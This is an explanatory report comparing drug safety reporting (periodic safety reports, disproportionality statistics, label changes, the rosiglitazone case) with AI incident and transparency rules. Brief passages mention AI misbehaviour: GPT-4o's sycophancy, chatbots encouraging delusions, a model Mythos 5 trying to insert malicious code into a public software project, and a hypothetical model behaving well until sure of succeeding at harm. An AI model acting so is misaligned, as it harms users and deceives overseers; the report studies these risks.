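| EU Code: incident report | Serious incident | 2 to 15 days, then every four weeks until resolved | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | No duty to publish |
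| SB 53 and RAISE: transparency report | New or substantially modified model | By the time of deployment | Public | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 and RAISE: safety framework | Material change | Within 30 days, plus a yearly review | Public | Yes, with redactions |
| SB 53 and RAISE: internal-use summary | None needed | Every three months or another permitted schedule | State office | No |
| SB 53: incident report | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger | State office, or another suitable authority for imminent danger | Anonymised yearly summary |
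| RAISE: incident report | Critical safety incident | 72 hours, plus a 24-hour warning to a suitable authority for imminent danger | State office | Anonymised yearly summary |

Neither the Code nor the two state laws require a developer to publish an updated system card for a deployed model on a fixed schedule, or to repeat its release tests on an unchanged model and publish the results. The recurring reports they do require go to regulators, and the reports required by the state laws cover only the risks of internal use.

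## How does periodic safety reporting for medicines work?

Medicines law sets a fixed reporting schedule, which the AI rules largely lack. In the EU, drug companies must submit a periodic safety update report (PSUR) on that schedule.

The duty to report periodically exists because clinical trials leave a lot unknown. The international standard for these reports, published by the European Medicines Agency (EMA) as *ICH guideline E2C (R2) on periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER)* (2013), notes that trials are small, often exclude people at higher risk or on other drugs, and provide little long-term data. Doctors also watch trial patients more closely than ordinary ones. The rule of three applies here as it does to AI tests. If none of 3,000 trial patients suffers liver failure, the true rate could still be one in 1,000.

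### Fast reports and periodic reports

Companies also send regulators fast reports, each about a single patient. Under the US rule, 21 CFR 314.80, a company has 15 calendar days to report a case that is both serious and unexpected. Serious cases include deaths, hospital stays and lasting disabilities, and a reaction is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't already list it. The EU sets the same deadline for every serious suspected reaction, including those on the label. Neither system requires the company to prove first that the drug caused the harm. These fast reports resemble the incident reports that the EU's AI code and the two state laws require by a deadline.

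Fast reports let regulators respond quickly to an alarming case, and they fill the databases in which regulators and companies look for patterns. But a single case rarely shows how common a reaction is or whether the drug still does more good than harm, so companies address those questions in the periodic report. EMA expects them to report urgent news by a faster route, and the guideline rules out using the periodic report to give first notice of an important finding or to detect new safety concerns.

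### Which rules are current

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, completed its first guideline on periodic safety update reports (PSURs) in 1996. The guideline covered only safety until a revision that took effect in January 2013 added the drug's benefits, because a risk is hard to judge without knowing what patients gain by accepting it. ICH also renamed the report the periodic benefit-risk evaluation report (PBRER), but the EU uses the new format under the old name.

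EMA's detailed instructions are in Module VII of its *Guidelines on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP)*, which cover the monitoring of medicines' safety. According to the guidelines, the agency revised the module in December 2013 to match the international format. The module should now be read with the *Explanatory Note to GVP Module VII* (2026), which EMA updated in April and will use as the basis for the next revision. The note also covers a July 2025 amendment to EU rules. Companies must now report in each PSUR whether measures meant to reduce a drug's risks have worked.

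The EU published a larger reform, consisting of a new regulation and directive, on December 3, according to *New EU Pharmaceutical Legislation adopted* (2026) by EPTRI, a European network for research on children's medicines. The new laws enter into force on December 23, but most of their provisions apply only from December 2028. For now, companies work under *Directive 2001/83/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), as amended. Citeline's *EU Pharma Revision Proposes Changes To Drug Safety Reporting* reports that the European Commission's original 2023 proposal kept companies' safety duties broadly the same and relaxed some of them for generics.

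The US has its own, narrower format. A company summarises and analyses the cases from the period and lists any action it took in response, but the periodic part of the rule largely leaves out foreign cases, later studies and the scientific literature. A company can get a waiver to send a PBRER instead, as the consultancy Certara (2024) explains. FDA's *Providing Postmarketing Periodic Safety Reports in the ICH E2C(R2) Format* (2016) gives guidance on doing so.

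### One report from start to finish

Suppose the EU approves a new drug on March 1, 2025, before any other regulator has, and the company starts selling it that day. March 1 becomes the drug's international birth date, the date a regulator anywhere first approved a product with that active ingredient. The reporting calendar runs from this date so that regulators in different countries can review the same information at the same time.

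The first data lock point is August 31, six months later. The company's data must be complete up to that day, as with the coverage date in Anthropic's risk reports. One report normally covers every approved use, dose and form of the ingredient.

**Patients exposed.** The company next estimates how many people have taken the drug, since 20 cases of liver injury among 1,000 patients is a much higher rate than 20 among a million. It often has to estimate this from sales. If it sold 18.25 million tablets and patients take one a day, dividing by 365 gives 50,000 patient-years of use. That could be 100,000 people who took the drug for six months or 200,000 who took it for three. A harm that takes four months to develop could appear only in the first group. EMA therefore prefers companies to report the number of patients together with the length of treatment, and it wants them to explain their method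 and any discrepancy with the previous report.

**Interval and cumulative data.** A report covering March to August presents what the company learned in those months (interval data) and interprets it using everything known about the drug (cumulative data). In a first report, the interval and cumulative post-marketing data are identical. By the tenth, most of the evidence will be old, and the company has to check whether the new data agree with it. Sources include trials, observational studies, laboratory work, published articles, reports of medication errors, and reports from doctors and patients. The report has 20 numbered sections, and the company must say so if it has nothing to report in one of them.

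A signal is information that suggests a new or changed link between a drug and a harm and is strong enough to justify investigation. The company lists the signals it finished evaluating during the period and those still open. For each finished evaluation, it explains how it reached one of three conclusions: the drug causes the harm, the drug may cause it, or the evidence is against a link. Clues include how soon the reaction began, whether it stopped when the patient stopped taking the drug, and whether it returned when the patient took the drug again. The company can't dismiss a case merely because the doctor who reported it thought the drug wasn't responsible.

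If the evidence is inconclusive, the signal stays open and the company returns to it in the next PSUR, or in another procedure if it is urgent. If EMA's safety committee agrees that the evidence refutes a signal, the company can close it and go back to routine monitoring. Companies and regulators thus have a record of which suspicions were refuted and why.

The company then weighs the drug's benefits against its risks. It assumes that the benefits outweighed the risks when the reporting period began, because regulators approved the drug on that basis. A short summary of the benefits is enough if little has changed, but if an important risk has emerged, the company has to reconsider the balance in detail. It must also decide whether the label needs to change and, if so, propose the wording.

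**Submission.** If the report covers up to 12 months, the company has 70 days after the data lock point to submit it, which makes the report in this example due on November 9. If it covers a longer period, the company has 90 days. Both limits are longer than the 30 days Anthropic allows itself. The PSUR has a section for important news that arrives after the data lock point. Anthropic's August report had similar late additions, which changed the rating.

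**Assessment and outcome.** EMA's *Periodic safety update reports (PSURs)* gives the timetable for the regulators' review. The dates below assume that the review begins on the day the report is due and that every step takes the full time allowed.

| Day of review | Date in the example | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 9, 2025 | Review begins |
| 60 | January 8, 2026 | Lead assessor's preliminary report |
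| 90 | February 7 | Comments from the company and committee members |
| 105 | February 22 | Updated report, if necessary |
| 120 | March 9 | Safety committee's recommendation |
| 134 | March 23 | Second committee's opinion, if the recommendation is to change anything |
| 201 | May 29 | European Commission's decision, where one is needed |

The safety committee can recommend keeping the drug's authorisation as it is, varying it (such as by adding a warning to the label), suspending it or revoking it. If the committee recommends no change, the review ends. A suspension is temporary, and the company must keep submitting PSURs during it. EMA notes that a wider scientific review may suit the most serious cases better than a PSUR assessment.

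A legally binding decision can therefore come 271 days after the data lock point. By then, the company in the example will have submitted its second PSUR, due on May 9. The system would be dangerously slow if regulators relied on it for urgent problems.

The reports go to regulators, and the public mainly sees the results, in EMA's published assessments and in revised labels. But drug companies have less room for secrecy than AI developers do, because EMA doesn't treat the standard contents of a PSUR as commercially confidential and shares its unredacted assessment with every company in the same review.

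### Why the intervals get longer

Both the EU and the US ask for frequent reports on a new drug and fewer as it ages. By default, the EU measures that age from the drug's launch there, and the US measures it from approval.

| Time on the market | EU | US |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | Every six months | Every three months |
| Third year | Yearly | Every three months |
| Fourth year | Yearly | Yearly |
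| Later | Every three years | Yearly |

Over ten years, a company that follows these defaults submits eight reports in the EU and 19 in the US. The US deadlines are also shorter, at 30 days for a quarterly report and 60 for a yearly one, but the reports contain less, which makes the deadlines easier to meet.

Regulators receive the early reports when they know least about the drug. In its first months on sale, a drug may reach many more people than took it in trials, including older and sicker patients whom the trials left out. Each later half-year adds proportionally less data. If a company reports every six months and the number of users stays constant, the latest six months account for all the post-marketing data in the first report, a fifth in the fifth report and about 5% after ten years. By then, each report would be nearly the same as the one before.

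This reasoning depends on the drug and its patients staying roughly the same. When regulators approve an old drug for a new disease or a new group of patients, experience with earlier patients is less informative, and the EMA warns that the interval between reports may shorten again. The FDA can return a drug to quarterly reports after approving a major change. Regulators can also request an extra PSUR at any time.

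### One calendar for each ingredient

Several companies often sell drugs with the same active ingredient. If each company timed its reports from its own approval date, regulators would review the same risk repeatedly, with only part of the evidence each time. The EU avoids this with its list of European Union reference dates, first published in October 2012, which sets the data lock point, the deadline and the interval between reports for each ingredient listed. Regulators then assess all the companies' PSURs on that ingredient together.

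The listed interval is legally binding and overrides the default. National regulators proposed intervals based on what they knew of each ingredient's risks, according to EMA's *Introductory cover note to the List of European Union reference dates* (2019). An old drug with many safety problems can therefore have a shorter interval than a newer one with few. EMA updates the list every month, but changes normally take effect six months later to give companies time to plan.

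Through a joint review, a finding about one company's product also reaches the other companies. If the safety committee recommends a new warning, it normally adopts one wording for every product in the review. Otherwise, patients taking different brands of the same ingredient could read different warnings.

In 2012, the EU also excused most generics from routine PSURs. Lawmakers wanted the work to be proportionate to the risk, and doctors have usually prescribed a generic's ingredient for years. A generic company also has less to contribute, because it may have only the published articles, while the original company has patient-level data from its own trials. Reports from different generic companies would mostly have summarised the same literature.

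Under this exemption, regulators might receive no PSUR at all for a widely used ingredient if the original company leaves the market or nearly all patients have switched to generics. The reference list therefore has a column in which regulators can require reports from generic companies, either because of a safety concern or because regulators would otherwise lack PSURs. Even when exempt, generic companies must send the fast reports on individual patients.

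### What the reports achieve

The evidence that PSURs are worth the money and effort is weaker than one would expect for such a large system. *The role of Periodic Safety Update Reports in the safety management*, a study of biological medicines, notes that companies and regulators spend significant resources on the reports but that the outcomes "have not been well described".

The share of periodic safety update reports (PSURs) that lead to regulatory action can overstate how much the reports contribute. Safety signals also come from single cases, active surveillance and published research, as *Characteristics of drugs safety signals that predict safety related product information update* describes. For example, a company may spot a problem in a journal article in May and propose a new warning in its September PSUR. The warning would count as a result of the PSUR, although the company could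 have proposed it without the report.

Counting the signals that first appear in a PSUR has the opposite bias. Companies are supposed to report important news before the next PSUR is due, so a low count could just mean that this faster reporting works. A high count would be worrying, because companies might be holding back news until the deadline.

The burden of periodic reporting is also spread widely. A full estimate would include the work of collecting and analysing the data, the assessors' time and the consequences of any change. For instance, when a review ends in a Commission decision to change a label, companies have five days after the committee's opinion to supply the text in all EU languages.

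A common complaint is that many PSURs are routine paperwork, and EMA's own instructions lend it some support. In its April note, EMA tells companies not to discuss at length new data that only confirm what was already known. It also tells assessors to consider whether a cumulative review or lists of individual cases are likely to be informative before requesting them, for example when the only new data on an established drug are spontaneous reports. This advice suggests that assessors sometimes request material that is unlikely to be informative. The exemption for generics and the longer intervals for older drugs are also attempts to cut uninformative reports.

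Defenders of PSURs reply that a cumulative review can reveal patterns that single reports can't. Suppose a company would normally expect two cases of a certain liver injury every six months among patients like those taking the example drug, but it hears of four. Even if the drug didn't cause the injury, chance would produce four or more cases about 14% of the time, so nobody could conclude much from one period. After six such periods, the company would have 24 cases instead of the expected 12. Chance would produce 24 or more only about 0.15% of the time. Each of the 24 doctors saw one sick patient and had little reason to suspect a pattern. Real comparisons are rougher, because doctors don't report every case and companies can only estimate the expected number.

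This reply was stronger when each company kept case reports in its own files. Since November 2017, companies have had access to the EU's central database of suspected reactions, and they must now monitor it. They can add up the cases without waiting for a PSUR. But the database alone doesn't show how many people took the drug, what later trials found, whether an earlier warning changed what doctors did, or whether the benefits still justify the risk. In a PSUR, a company must combine all of this and defend its conclusion to an assessor who can reject it.

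Comparing ingredients before and after the 2012 exemption, when generic companies stopped reporting, would mostly show the value of duplicate reports, because the original companies usually went on submitting periodic safety update reports (PSURs) for the same ingredients. To learn how much the first report on an ingredient adds, regulators would have to stop receiving PSURs for some drugs altogether and see whether they took longer to notice problems.

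## How is a warning signal found in incident data?

A periodic safety report can discuss only the signals that somebody has already found. In medicine, regulators find many of them in databases of spontaneous reports, which doctors, patients and companies send when they suspect that a drug harmed someone. The EU's database, EudraVigilance, received about 1.77 million reports in 2025, according to the European Medicines Agency's *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance* (2026). Ball and Dal Pan (2022) write in *"Artificial Intelligence" for Pharmacovigilance* that the US database receives nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand from the public. Regulators use fairly simple statistics to decide which of these reports to examine more closely.

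### Why reports can't give a rate

The rate at which a drug causes a harm is the number of people it harmed divided by the number who took it. A database of spontaneous reports contains neither number, because doctors and patients report only some of the cases they see, and nobody reports the patients who took the drug without harm.

Suppose a database holds 20 reports of liver injury for one drug. If doctors report one case in 20 and a million people take the drug, then 400 people had the injury, or 0.04%. If doctors report half of all cases and only 10,000 people take the drug, the same 20 reports mean a rate of 0.4%, ten times as high. Companies' estimates of the number of users help, but EMA acknowledges that these are often hard to obtain and check.

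### Comparing one drug with all the others

Analysts can't calculate a rate, so they check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports for one drug than of the reports for all other drugs. Suppose a database has 1,000 reports for a drug, 20 of which name the event, and 99,000 reports for other drugs, 200 of which name it.

| | Reports naming the event | Reports not naming it | Total |
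|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | a = 20 | b = 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | c = 200 | d = 98,800 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) compares the two shares:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)] = 0.02 / 0.00202 ≈ 9.9

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) compares the odds instead:

ROR = (a / b) / (c / d) = (20 × 98,800) / (980 × 200) ≈ 10.1

The two ratios are close because the event is rare in both rows. Both would be about 1 if the drug and the event were unrelated. The comparison also corrects for some under-reporting. If doctors reported one in 20 reactions of every kind, for every drug, all four numbers would shrink by the same factor and the ratios wouldn't change.

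Both ratios are erratic when there are few reports. Suppose that, if a drug and an event were unrelated, we would expect 0.01 reports naming both, and then one such report arrives. That is 100 times the expected number, but a single report is very weak evidence. Bayesian measures handle this by starting from the assumption that the drug and the event are unrelated, and moving away from it only as reports accumulate. Statisticians call this shrinkage. One such measure is the information component (IC). With the usual constants, the formula in *Pharmacovigilance study on old drugs repurposed for rare diseases across different indications* comes very close to this:

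IC = log₂[(observed + 1) / (expected + 1)]

For the single report, shrinkage reduces the ratio inside the brackets from 100 to about 2. In the main example, 220 of the 100,000 reports mention the event, so the expected number for a drug with 1,000 reports is 2.2. Shrinkage reduces the ratio of observed to expected reports from 20 / 2.2, or 9.1, to 21 / 3.2, or 6.6, which gives an IC of about 2.7. The reduction is much smaller here because there are 20 reports of the event instead of one.

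Analysts then apply thresholds. The ones below come from *Androgenetic alopecia drugs and male infertility*, a study of hair-loss drugs, and are common in the field. The study also requires at least three reports of the event.

| Measure | Usual threshold | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with a chi-squared statistic of at least 4 | 9.9, with a chi-squared statistic of about 146 |
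| ROR | Lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 1 | 6.3 |
| IC | Above 0 after subtracting two standard deviations | About 2.0 |

The example passes easily, but many real cases are borderline, and whether they count as signals can depend on the analyst's rules. The hair-loss study counts a signal only if it passes every test the researchers ran, while *Assessing the risk of adverse drug events from combining aromatase inhibitors*, a study of cancer drugs, accepts one that passes two of three.

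A PRR of 9.9 describes what people report, so it doesn't mean that the drug makes the event 9.9 times as likely. *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems* warns that reading such ratios as rates or as proof of cause can create unjustified alarm. But the ratios do carry some information about risk, because they correlate with the relative risks that researchers later find in epidemiological studies, as the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017) notes.

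### How publicity, duplicates and masking mislead

Suppose a newspaper links the drug in the example to the event, and 30 more patients who had the event send in reports. The drug now has 50 such reports out of 1,030, and the PRR rises from 9.9 to 24, although the drug is as safe as before. Publicity about the drug in general distorts the PRR less, because if it doubles the reports of every kind of event, the share of the drug's reports that name this event stays the same.

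Duplicate reports have a similar effect. A patient, a hospital and a drug company may all report the same case. If ten of the 20 reports were duplicates, the true PRR would be about 5. EMA assessed 202,820 pairs of possible duplicates in 2025 and created 106,666 merged reports from the cases it judged to be the same.

Masking does the opposite and hides a real signal. Suppose another drug is well known for causing the event, so that 2,000 of the 99,000 background reports name the event instead of 200. The event then makes up about 2% of the reports in both rows, the PRR falls to 0.99, and the signal disappears. An analyst can remove that drug from the comparison, or compare reports only within a subgroup, such as one age group or region. EMA reports that in large international databases, subgroup analysis finds more real reactions and raises fewer false alarms, though small databases may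 not have enough cases for it.

### How well the methods find known harms

Researchers test these methods on harms that doctors already know about. One comparison tried 15 sets of rules on 220 products in seven databases, four of them belonging to drug companies. EMA concludes from it that the choice of ratio matters little, because different ratios can perform about equally well with suitable thresholds. If the thresholds are too low, assessors get too many false alarms, and if they are too high, real harms are detected late or not at all. EMA advises reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, since a drug may cause a real harm while raising the risk only slightly. It also notes that the share of alarms that are false tends to grow the longer a drug has been on the market.

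In a separate test of five automated methods, the best one detected 87% of the known signals that had more than three reports, on average about 16 months before the regulator's expert committee investigated them. That figure leaves out harms with fewer reports, and the methods also depend on somebody suspecting the drug in the first place. If a drug slightly increases heart attacks among elderly patients, each doctor may blame the patient's age and report nothing.

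### From a signal to a decision

A high ratio is only a reason to read the underlying reports. The European Medicines Agency's *Questions & answers on signal management* (2026) describes the next steps. First, whoever found the signal validates it by checking whether the evidence suggests a new link or a change in a known one. A lead assessor or lead country then confirms it. EMA's safety committee decides how urgent it is, based on the possible effect on public health and on the balance between the drug's benefits and risks. If the committee needs more data, it usually gives the company two months to supply them and takes 60 days to assess them. According to Ball and Dal Pan, deciding whether a drug caused a reported harm still depends mainly on expert judgement.

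In 2025, EMA reviewed 1,201 potential signals, about two thirds of which came from screening the database. It closed 894, kept 99 under observation, was still working on 175 and passed 33 to the safety committee. National regulators supplied another 27, bringing the total to 60. The committee recommended updating the product information for 26 of these, including appendicitis with the schizophrenia drug clozapine and eyelash growth with the cancer drug afatinib. It considered routine monitoring sufficient for 12 others.

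Fewer than 3% of EMA's potential signals reached the committee. This low yield is acceptable because missing a real signal may lead to deaths, whereas checking a false alarm takes only some expert time. More screening by companies seems to have added little. In a pilot from 2018 to 2025, companies screened the database for selected ingredients and sent regulators 61 signals, of which 13 were valid and one was eventually confirmed. The EU has ended the pilot, though companies may still find other signals in their own data.

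### What AI developers can count

A developer that runs its own AI service knows how many conversations people have with it and can search them for harmful exchanges without waiting for complaints. The developer can therefore often estimate the rate of harmful exchanges, whereas a drug regulator can't estimate the rate of side effects from spontaneous reports.

Suppose a developer expects, based on past data, that its model will encourage a user's delusions in three conversations per million. In the next 10 million conversations, it expects 30 such cases and finds 50. If the cases occur independently, the standard deviation of the count is the square root of the expected number, or about 5.5. The count is therefore (50 − 30) / √30 ≈ 3.7 standard deviations above expectation. Chance alone would produce 50 or more cases about once in 1,900 such periods, so the developer has good reason to investigate.

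Developers have published some rates of this kind. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users at the time, so the second figure is equivalent to about 1.2 million people a week. These estimates count users who showed signs of distress, whether or not ChatGPT had harmed them. OpenAI cautioned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in measurement can change the estimates considerably.

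In January 2026, researchers at Anthropic and their co-authors published an analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe potential for such distortion in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. The rate seemed to rise over time, but they couldn't establish why, since it is much easier to detect a change like this in usage data than to explain it.

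### What gets in the way

Because harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 30 of the 10 million conversations are harmful, and the classifier catches 90% of them but also flags one in 10,000 harmless conversations. It will flag 27 harmful conversations and about 1,000 harmless ones. If an update raises the false alarm rate by a tenth, the classifier will flag about 100 more harmless conversations, five times the excess in the earlier example. A developer therefore needs a second check on flagged conversations, and should run any new classifier on old conversations before comparing one month with the next.

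Harmful conversations also tend to cluster, because one person in crisis may return to the chatbot many times. If every affected user had four such conversations, the standard deviation would double, and 50 conversations would be only 1.8 standard deviations above the expected number. The developer can avoid this problem by counting users instead of conversations, if it can tell which conversations belong to the same person.

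A developer that watches many harms at once will get some false alarms by chance. With 1,000 categories like the one in the example, each checked weekly, chance alone would produce an excess as large as 50 against an expected 30 about 27 times a year. Stricter thresholds would reduce that number but delay the discovery of real problems. Vaccine regulators have the same problem and use sequential tests, which limit the overall chance of a false alarm even when the data are checked repeatedly.

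Privacy limits what a developer can look at. People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell a doctor, and some business customers don't allow the developer to store their data. Developers can have a model read the conversations and show staff only totals, which protects users better but makes it harder to check the model's work. If a developer deletes conversations after 30 days and learns of a new kind of harm in the third month, it can't see when the problem started. The developer of an open-weight model usually can't count uses, because people run the model on their own computers.

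Even an accurate count of incidents doesn't show whether the model caused the harm. People may seek out a chatbot because they are already in distress, so a high rate of suicidal conversations could reflect who uses the product rather than what it does to them. Developers can investigate this by giving an update to a random group of users and comparing them with everyone else. If the groups differ by more than chance would explain, the update is the likely cause. This works well for detecting the effects of a change between two versions, but not for harms that both versions cause equally.

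Many harms also occur outside the chat. A developer may see a user ask for a polite email to a pensioner, but not the fraud that follows. Code that a model writes may fail in a hospital months later. Someone outside the developer has to notice such harms, connect them to an AI system and report them.

### Adverse event reporting for AI

*Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, 2025) proposes a government reporting system for this purpose. It reviews 21 studies of US reporting systems and compares 11 existing systems, mostly in health, transport and computer security.

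Gailmard and colleagues would make reporting mandatory only for narrowly defined severe events, such as safety-critical failures, security breaches and malicious model behaviour. The duty would fall mainly on the core developers, who know most about how their systems fail. Everyone else, including users and businesses that build on the models, could report voluntarily, and voluntary reports would also cover less severe harms. Gailmard and colleagues want to start narrow because vague, broad duties could swamp a small agency with trivial reports. The agency could widen the definition later.

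Companies and users also need a reason to report, since a report can bring lawsuits and bad press. Gailmard and colleagues suggest legal protection for those who report promptly and haven't been wilfully negligent. They base this on the US Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs. People who file reports are protected from some penalties, including suspension of their flying certificates.

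Adverse event reports arguably have an advantage over periodic reports in which companies assess their own risks. A real event triggers the report, so the company has less discretion over what to disclose, and the regulator gets the underlying facts instead of the company's summary. This is a fair point about reports like Anthropic's, but a company still has to recognise the event and decide that it meets the definition. A narrow definition would probably have excluded GPT-4o's sycophancy in April 2025, at least at first. Voluntary reports might have caught it, since many users noticed it within days.

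Gailmard and colleagues concede that reports can't show how large a risk is without figures on how often people use a model and for what. AI regulators could solve this more easily than drug regulators, by requiring developers to supply usage counts with their reports. Regulators could then distinguish a hundred reports in a million conversations from a hundred in a billion, which is a rate a thousand times lower.

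Existing public databases don't have such counts. The AI Incident Database, a non-governmental project, accepts voluntary submissions and offers no formal legal protection to the people who make them. Much of its material comes from the press, so it mainly captures harms that are visible, newsworthy and easy to connect to AI. It can show that a certain kind of failure happens, and its case descriptions can help developers look for the same failure in their own systems. But an increase in entries may only reflect journalists' growing interest in AI, and news stories rarely identify the model snapshot involved.

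Someone could still build a two-by-two table from such a database, for example to check whether self-harm makes up an unusually large share of one chatbot's incidents. But masking would be a serious problem, because if most of the other incidents involved a single popular chatbot with the same fault, the first chatbot's share would not look unusual. Publicity would also distort the table, since one widely reported lawsuit can prompt many people to come forward with similar stories about the same product.

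### Catastrophes that haven't happened

Counting incidents gives only a loose upper limit on the risk of a catastrophe that has not happened. Suppose people have ten billion conversations with a model in a year, and none leads to an attack that kills thousands. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the rate of such attacks is still three a year. Lowering that limit to three per century would take a century without an attack at the same level of use.

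Even this calculation is too generous, because it assumes that the future will resemble the past. A new model may be able to help with an attack that was beyond every earlier one, which would make the earlier models' lack of incidents almost irrelevant. Attackers also adapt, and a careful one could spread the work over many innocent-looking conversations that no classifier flags. A model that behaved well until it was confident of succeeding at something harmful would also show no incidents beforehand.

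Near misses are more informative than a count of zero incidents. When Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project, it showed that it would try to attack real people, a possibility that months without a known incident couldn't have ruled out. But estimating the probability of catastrophe from a handful of near misses also requires estimating how likely the remaining safeguards are to fail, and there is little data on that either. For the worst risks, a developer has to argue from what its models can do and how well its safeguards resist deliberate attack, even if it has never recorded a serious incident.

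## When do drug labels change, and do the changes work?

After regulators accept that a drug probably causes a harm, doctors and patients still have to learn about it. The drug's label, the official product information that lists approved uses, doses and warnings, is the main place to look.

### How a finding reaches the label

In the United States, a company normally needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it changes a drug label. eCFR's *Supplements and other changes to an approved NDA* sets out this rule and its main exception, the "changes being effected" supplement, which lets a company start distributing the new label as soon as the FDA receives the paperwork. A company can use this route to add or strengthen a warning, make the dosing instructions safer or delete a false claim that the drug works. It generally has to wait for approval to weaken a warning.

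The company must have new information and, for a warning, enough evidence that the drug causes the harm. The FDA clarified both conditions in a 2008 rule (Federal Register, 2008). Without these conditions, a company worried about lawsuits could fill its label with remote risks, and doctors would struggle to find the important ones. The company also needs prior approval to change the summary at the top of the label, so a new warning may at first appear only further down.

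Until 2007, the FDA relied on companies to update their labels voluntarily, according to DIA Global Forum's *Around the Globe*. A law passed that year lets the agency order a change. FDA's *Safety Labeling Changes* (2025), a draft that would replace guidance from 2013, describes the procedure. The FDA sends the company a letter with proposed wording, and the company has 30 days to submit a new label or a rebuttal. If the FDA and the company disagree, they normally have up to 30 days to discuss it, after which the FDA has 15 days to issue an order. The company then has 15 days to comply, unless it appeals within five days. The FDA generally approves the resulting label within 15 days and expects the company to have it on its website ten days later.

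Those steps add up to 115 days for a company that resists but doesn't appeal. They begin only once the FDA has decided the label should change, and investigating the signal may already have taken years. A company that defies an order risks fines of up to $1 million per proceeding, which a large drug company could easily afford, but the FDA can also have the drug seized. The FDA expects orders to be rare.

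The FDA can order a new warning based on a new analysis of old data, even if neither the drug nor its use has changed. If the same finding affects several companies' products, the FDA intends to write to all of them on the same day.

In the EU, the European Medicines Agency's safety committee can recommend new label wording after reviewing a safety signal or a periodic safety report (PSUR), and the companies then change their labels. The committee or a national regulator may also decide that doctors should get a letter.

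### From a line of text to a withdrawal

The FDA approves hundreds of safety-related label changes a year, according to *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions*. Many add a reaction to the list of known side effects. A more serious risk goes under warnings and precautions, or becomes a contraindication, meaning that certain patients shouldn't take the drug. The most prominent warning is the boxed warning, which has a black border.

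If a warning isn't enough, the FDA can restrict who may prescribe or receive the drug, through a programme called a risk evaluation and mitigation strategy (REMS). The last resort is to take the drug off the market.

Few doctors reread the label of a drug they have prescribed for years, so regulators also publish alerts and bulletins. For urgent matters in the EU, the company or the regulator sends doctors and pharmacists a letter, called a "direct healthcare professional communication", about what they need to do differently. *Improving patient safety through medicine risk communication* finds that formats and channels still vary widely between European countries.

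The evidence behind label changes ranges from animal studies and clinical trials to single case reports. *A time-indexed reference standard* notes that the FDA doesn't document how its panels weigh this evidence. Outsiders therefore have trouble predicting which findings will lead to a warning.

### How often regulators learn something new

In the best-known count, Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that they found 123 later safety events over a median follow-up of 11.7 years: 61 boxed warnings, 59 safety communications and three withdrawals. These events affected 71 of the drugs (32%), and the first typically came about four years after approval. Psychiatric drugs, biological medicines and drugs approved close to the FDA's deadline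 had more events than other drugs.

The delay is partly due to the small, short trials behind most approvals. The Hospitalist's account of the study notes that these trials usually enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less.

A newer study, *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, covers 52 cancer drugs that received accelerated approval, which the FDA grants on early evidence, between 2011 and 2020. It found a later safety action for 36 of them, or 69%, after a median of 2.2 years. The study counts ordinary warnings, which Downing left out, so this figure can't be compared directly with Downing's 32%. Six of the cancer drugs got a boxed warning, four had a safety communication and two left the market over safety. By Downing's definition, at most 12 of the 52 had an event, or 23%, though many of the 52 had been on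 sale for less time than the drugs Downing studied.

Some problems take much longer to appear. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* cites an older study in which only half of new boxed warnings came within seven years of a drug's introduction. Frontier AI models may gain millions of users within days, so their faults could emerge faster. But developers replace models quickly, so a fault that takes even a year to find will often be in a model its developer no longer promotes.

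### Rosiglitazone, 2007 to 2015

In May 2007, researchers at the Cleveland Clinic pooled the results of earlier trials of rosiglitazone, a type 2 diabetes drug that GlaxoSmithKline sold as Avandia. They found a 43% higher risk of heart attack and a 64% higher risk of death from cardiovascular disease, according to BioCentury's *Avandia rosiglitazone regulatory update*.

Many doctors cut back on prescribing rosiglitazone before Canada's regulator issued its warning in November 2007. *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* shows that dispensing peaked that May and had fallen substantially by October. Use continued to fall until 2010, but the study couldn't determine whether the warning had sped up the decline.

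The FDA added the heart attack risk to rosiglitazone's boxed warning in November 2007. The warning, as quoted by MDedge, described the pooled result and three other studies, with 14,067 patients, that had neither confirmed nor ruled out the risk. It called the data as a whole "inconclusive". This was a fair account of the evidence, but it gave doctors little help in deciding whether to prescribe the drug.

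In 2010, the FDA decided to restrict rosiglitazone, while the EU suspended it, although the two regulators had much the same evidence. Under requirements the FDA issued in May 2011, doctors had to enrol in a programme, and patients had to acknowledge that they understood the risks.

On November 25, 2013, the FDA announced that it would lift the prescribing restrictions after reviewing data from a large, long-term trial. *Rosiglitazone-containing Diabetes Medicines* (2013) reports that the agency found no higher risk of heart attack with rosiglitazone than with metformin or sulfonylurea, two standard treatments. The FDA ended the rest of the programme on December 16, 2015.

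The FDA added the boxed warning about six months after the first strong signal, and the restrictions after about three years. It took another five years to remove the restrictions completely. They may have been reasonable in 2010, because the danger looked plausible and patients had alternatives. But the FDA was slower to relax its position than to tighten it. By 2015 doctors had newer diabetes drugs, so the reversal may have made little difference.

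### Do doctors change what they prescribe?

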